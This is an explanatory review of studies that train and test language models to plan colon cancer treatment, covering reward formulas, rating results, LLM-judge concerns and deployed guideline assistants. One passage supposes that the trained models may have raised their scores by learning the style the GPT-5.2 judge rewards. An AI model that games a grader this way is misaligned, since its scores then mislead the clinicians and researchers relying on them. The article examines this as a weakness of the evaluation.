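R = G × [1 + 0.5 × 2|P ∩ E| / (|P| + |E|)].

G is 1 if the model chose the same type of therapy as the oncologists, such as chemotherapy, and 0 if it didn't. P is the set of drugs in the model's plan, E is the set in the experts' plan, and |P ∩ E| is the number of drugs they share. The fraction equals the F1 score for the two drug lists. An answer with the wrong type of therapy scores 0, even if it names some of the right drugs.

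Suppose the experts chose FOLFOX and bevacizumab, which count as four drugs in the formula. The first three answers in the table are assumed to match the experts' type of therapy.

| Model's plan | Drugs shared | Fraction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFOX and bevacizumab | 4 | 1 | 1.50 |
| FOLFOX and cetuximab | 3 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| CAPOX and bevacizumab | 2 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Surgery alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

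Lyu and colleagues' "Safety-Oriented" reward has no penalty for a dangerous drug, and two-thirds of the maximum reward depends only on the type of therapy. The plan with cetuximab receives a higher reward than the plan with CAPOX, even for a patient whose KRAS mutation rules out cetuximab.

### Results on 79 patients

In the main test, the model had to name every type of therapy worth considering for a patient, choosing from surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy, targeted therapy and palliative care. GatorOnco's answer matched the oncologists' exactly for 73 of the 79 patients (92.4%). The original Llama 3.1 8B, MedGemma 27B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B each matched for between 55 and 68 patients. A plan with the wrong chemotherapy drugs could still count as correct.

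GatorOnco got only five more patients right than the best of the other models. For a lead of five, the p value is lowest if there were five patients whom only GatorOnco got right and none whom only the other model got right. Even then, the coin-toss formula gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.06, so the lead is not significant at the usual threshold. GatorOnco's lead over the weakest model is much larger.

The other models also answered without searching the guideline. Supplying guideline text greatly improved GPT-4's answers about surveillance intervals, so the search might explain part of GatorOnco's lead. To measure the search's effect separately, the team would have to give the other models the same search tool.

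### Is GatorOnco as good as an oncologist?

Five UF Health oncologists rated 237 treatment plans from 1 to 5 without knowing where each plan came from. Each test patient had one plan from GatorOnco, one from the original Llama 3.1 8B and one from the hospital's oncologists. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

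| Criterion | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | 0.626 |
| Use of current guidelines | 4.04 | 3.98 | 0.679 |
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 0.645 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 0.757 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 0.849 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that GatorOnco performs at expert level. Its plans scored an average of 0.14 points higher than the oncologists' across the five criteria, but almost all of this lead comes from readability and completeness. The original Llama's plans also scored higher than the oncologists' for readability (4.22) and completeness (3.77) but received only 2.72 for safety, so a poor plan can evidently be readable and complete.

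Correctness and safety scores are better tests of the claim. Their nearly identical averages make a large average difference unlikely, but the team tested only for differences and set no equivalence margin. Rare dangerous advice would also barely change the average. If one plan in 40 scored 1 for safety instead of 4.22, the average would fall by only 0.08. The paper does not report how many plans received the lowest safety scores.

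The raters agreed least about correctness and safety. Even these agreement figures may be too high, because they include the original Llama's plans. Raters can easily agree that a bad plan is worse than a good one, but find it harder to agree on which of two good plans is better.

The human plans came from clinic notes that doctors wrote between 2012 and 2025 to record decisions for colleagues, not to score well on a five-part scale. The annotating oncologists completed or corrected plans that were incomplete or clearly wrong. An oncologist who set out to write a full plan might have scored higher than these edited notes. Older plans could also have lost points if raters judged them by newer guidelines.

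The training notes, the human plans and the raters all came from UF Health, so the ratings may partly reflect local preferences. Two of the five raters had helped annotate the cases and might have recognised some of the plans.

The study did not test leading closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It therefore shows that training and guideline search greatly improved a small model, but not that a hospital would do better with GatorOnco than with a strong general model and the same guidelines. Lyu and colleagues describe GatorOnco as a prototype that still needs, among other things, a way to refer cases to a doctor when it is unsure.

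### A test that starts with one line

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) made the model collect the oncologists' findings itself, whereas GatorOnco's cases already contained them. The study used the records of 950 adults with colon cancer at UCSF: 665 for training, 143 for choosing the best version of each model and 142 for testing. GPT-5.2 extracted the first-line drug treatment and the oncologist's reasons for it from the notes, and turned the remaining information into a searchable record.

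The model first receives a one-line summary of the patient. It then has five turns, and in each one it can either ask for facts or recommend a treatment. It can ask several questions in one turn, but each must be about a single recorded fact, such as the KRAS status. A filter rejects requests for a judgement, such as whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy. For every accepted question, a search program returns the closest entry in the patient's record.

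The opening line can still reveal information relevant to treatment. Under the instructions for writing it, it should include the cancer's stage and any serious illnesses, and one of the examples includes biomarker results. The team also selected patients who had a recorded course of chemotherapy, so the model never has to recognise a patient who needs only surgery.

The search program cannot report that a fact is missing. If the record has no BRAF result, a question about BRAF returns the nearest other entry, perhaps the KRAS result. The entry is labelled, so a model that checks the label could detect the mismatch. But an evaluation of planning under uncertainty should also include the ordinary answer that nobody has done the test yet.

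### How the UCSF score works

GPT-5.2 also serves as the judge. It gives each attempt three marks from 0 to 5, for gathering information, for matching the documented drug regimen, and for reasoning. The score is

score = (information + regimen + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2f − 0.4u,

where f is 1 if the model broke the required format and u is 1 if it made no recommendation within five turns. An attempt with marks of 4, 3 and 3 would score 10/15, or 0.67, if the model followed the format and finished in time.

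The information mark falls if the model recommends a treatment too early or keeps asking questions after it has enough information. The regimen mark ignores doses and deducts only a little for an equivalent regimen, such as CAPOX when the oncologist chose FOLFOX. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would give no credit for that choice.

The team compared two training methods, GRPO and GDPO. GRPO, which Lyu and colleagues also used, compares the total scores of several attempts at a case. A thorough investigation that ends in the wrong drug can therefore score the same as a careless one that ends in the right drug. GDPO avoids this by comparing the attempts on each part of the score before combining the results.

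GDPO worked better than GRPO for Llama, which averaged 0.609 on the 142 test patients after GDPO training and 0.571 after GRPO training. Llama averaged 0.339 before training, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.512. (The paper's text gives the GDPO model's regimen mark as 2.791, but that is its reasoning mark. The tables give 3.453 for the regimen, which fits the overall score.) The training also helped two other small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4-9B, but more than half of their improvement came from finishing more often and so avoiding the penalty. The team trained each version only once, so another run might rank the two methods differently.

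### The comparison with oncologists

Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules, with one oncologist per case. Each model attempted every case three times, for a total of 102 attempts. The table's counts of unfinished attempts and scores without the penalty are calculated from the published averages.

| | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Unfinished | Questions per case | Published score | Score without the penalty for not finishing |
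|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with GDPO | 2.931 | 3.382 | 2.804 | 2 of 102 | 11.3 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Oncologists | 3.000 | 2.912 | 2.676 | 0 of 34 | 9.4 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.971 | 2.951 | 3.000 | 13 of 102 | 37.8 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| Llama with GRPO | 2.647 | 3.206 | 2.608 | 7 of 102 | 4.6 | 0.537 | 0.564 |

GPT-5.2 scored below the oncologists only because it sometimes failed to commit. Without the penalty, its score is

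(2.971 + 2.951 + 3.000) / 15 = 0.595,

which is above the oncologists' 0.573.

An unfinished attempt also lowers GPT-5.2's regimen score, because the judge is instructed to give 0 when there is no recommendation. If all 13 unfinished attempts received 0, the other 89 averaged 3.38, compared with 3.45 for Llama with GDPO by the same calculation. When GPT-5.2 did recommend a treatment, it therefore matched the documented plan almost as well as the specially trained model. On all 142 test patients the gap is somewhat larger, 3.25 against 3.49. GPT-5.2 may have failed to finish the harder cases, in which case these figures overstate how well it performs.

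GPT-5.2 asked four times as many questions as the oncologists and scored almost the same for gathering information. Looking up an extra fact in a finished record takes little effort, but in a clinic some of those questions would require another blood test or scan and delay treatment.

The five-turn limit may have put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. The published prompt includes instructions to order tests in sequence and build the case from the ground up, but not the limit. However, the paper's formal description includes the remaining turns in what a model can observe. The Llama models could learn the limit from the penalties during training. A clear instruction to recommend a treatment by the fifth turn might have removed much of the gap, but the team doesn't report testing one. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the newer GPT-5.5 had the opposite fault and often committed too early, so the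 set-up may matter as much as the model.

The 34 cases are also too few to establish that the trained Llama is better than an oncologist. The model led by 0.027. If the oncologists' scores varied between patients as much as the model's did on the full test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, which is larger than the lead. The UCSF team calls the comparison suggestive and does not claim that the model performs at a clinician's level.

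### What the judge rewards

The use of GPT-5.2 as the judge is a larger concern than the sample size. It marked the attempts in both training and testing, so the Llama models had thousands of chances to learn what earned a high mark, while the oncologists had none. If GPT-5.2 gives higher marks to a certain way of explaining decisions, part of the trained model's lead could come from learning that style.

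GPT-5.2 also marked its own attempts and received the highest mark for reasoning. It had built the patient records and extracted the reference plans, so if it misread a note then, it could repeat the mistake when marking. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of its marks with an oncologist's. A few specialists could mark the same attempts without knowing their source, which would show how far the scores can be trusted.

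A low score against the reference plan does not necessarily mean a bad recommendation. The four oncologists averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for the regimen. On the judge's scale, 2 means the right class of drug but the wrong regimen, and 3 means the right regimen, or an equivalent, with a weakness such as a missing component. The oncologists may often have disagreed with the doctor who treated the patient, or the record may have lacked something that doctor knew.

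The team chose documented plans over guidelines because doctors often have good reasons to depart from a guideline. But some departures are mistakes, and a model that learns from these plans may learn the mistakes too. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of one US health system in which about 25% of colorectal cancer patients received a first treatment that did not follow the guidelines.

The model may also learn particular doctors' habits. Three oncologists were responsible for the plans of 103 of the 142 test patients. The team divided the data by patient, not by doctor, so the training set probably included many of the same oncologists' decisions. A model could then score well by learning which of two acceptable regimens those doctors usually prefer. GPT-5.2 and the four visiting oncologists had less chance to learn these preferences. Testing the model on another hospital's patients would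 help show whether it plans treatment better or has learned these doctors' preferences.

### Assistants already in use

Some doctors already use assistants that draw on guidelines. In May 2025 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) launched its Guidelines Assistant, developed with Google Cloud using Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2025). It covers ASCO's guidelines for all cancers. ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, says in The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making* that the tool answers only from those guidelines and is meant to alert the user when they contain no answer. Each answer links to the source, with the supporting sentences highlighted.

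These links make an answer easier to check, but a correct quotation can still come from guidance for a different kind of patient. Hudis reports that early users found shortcomings in the answers, but gives no error rate. ASCO does not intend the tool for clinical decision support. There appears to be no published measurement of its accuracy on colorectal cancer questions.

The same is true of OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant. Millions of clinicians already use it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. In 2026 OpenEvidence added ASCO's guidelines and flowcharts to its answers, and it is adding a Memorial Sloan Kettering database on the meaning of tumour mutations. One of the UCSF study's authors also works for the company. Wide use doesn't show that OpenEvidence is accurate, and the published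 colorectal studies don't include either product.

The measured results come from smaller research projects, such as the Ankara test of Gemini 2.5 with a guideline in its prompt and the screening chatbot that interviewed 50 people in China. The chatbot's prompt is also a simpler way to make a model ask for missing facts. *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* compared three prompts in conversations with 15 simulated users. The first prompt only told the model to act as a screening assistant. The second listed the facts the model needed and told it to ask for one missing fact at a time, and the third added rules for clear and personal advice. Four gastroenterologists rated the third prompt above the first on all six criteria, including information gathering and accuracy of the recommendation. The third was significantly better than the second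 only on clarity and safety.

Most of the improvement in gathering information therefore seems to have come with the second prompt. The team also added guideline material at that step, so the list of questions may not account for all of the improvement. Screening advice also depends on a short, predictable list of facts, whereas the facts needed to choose drugs for metastatic cancer are less predictable, because one result can determine which question matters next.

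Two registered studies should provide better evidence on treatment. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a study of 180 rectal cancer patients at Shandong Cancer Hospital in China. A model on the hospital's own computers will receive the same case summary as the tumour board before each meeting, and the doctors won't see its advice. The researchers plan to measure whether the model and the board agree on treatment and identify the same missing tests. They will exclude patients with severely incomplete records or without a full MRI report, so the study won't test the model on the cases with the largest gaps. The last patient's final visit for the main measure is expected in June 2027.

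The other study, a randomised trial at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in China, covers five cancers, including colorectal cancer, according to TrialX (2026). Syfrah describes the design: forty junior doctors will write tumour-board reports using either a language model or ordinary information searches, and three experts will score the reports. Unlike tests of a model working alone, this trial can show whether a model helps doctors write better plans. Neither study appears to have published results by December 2026.
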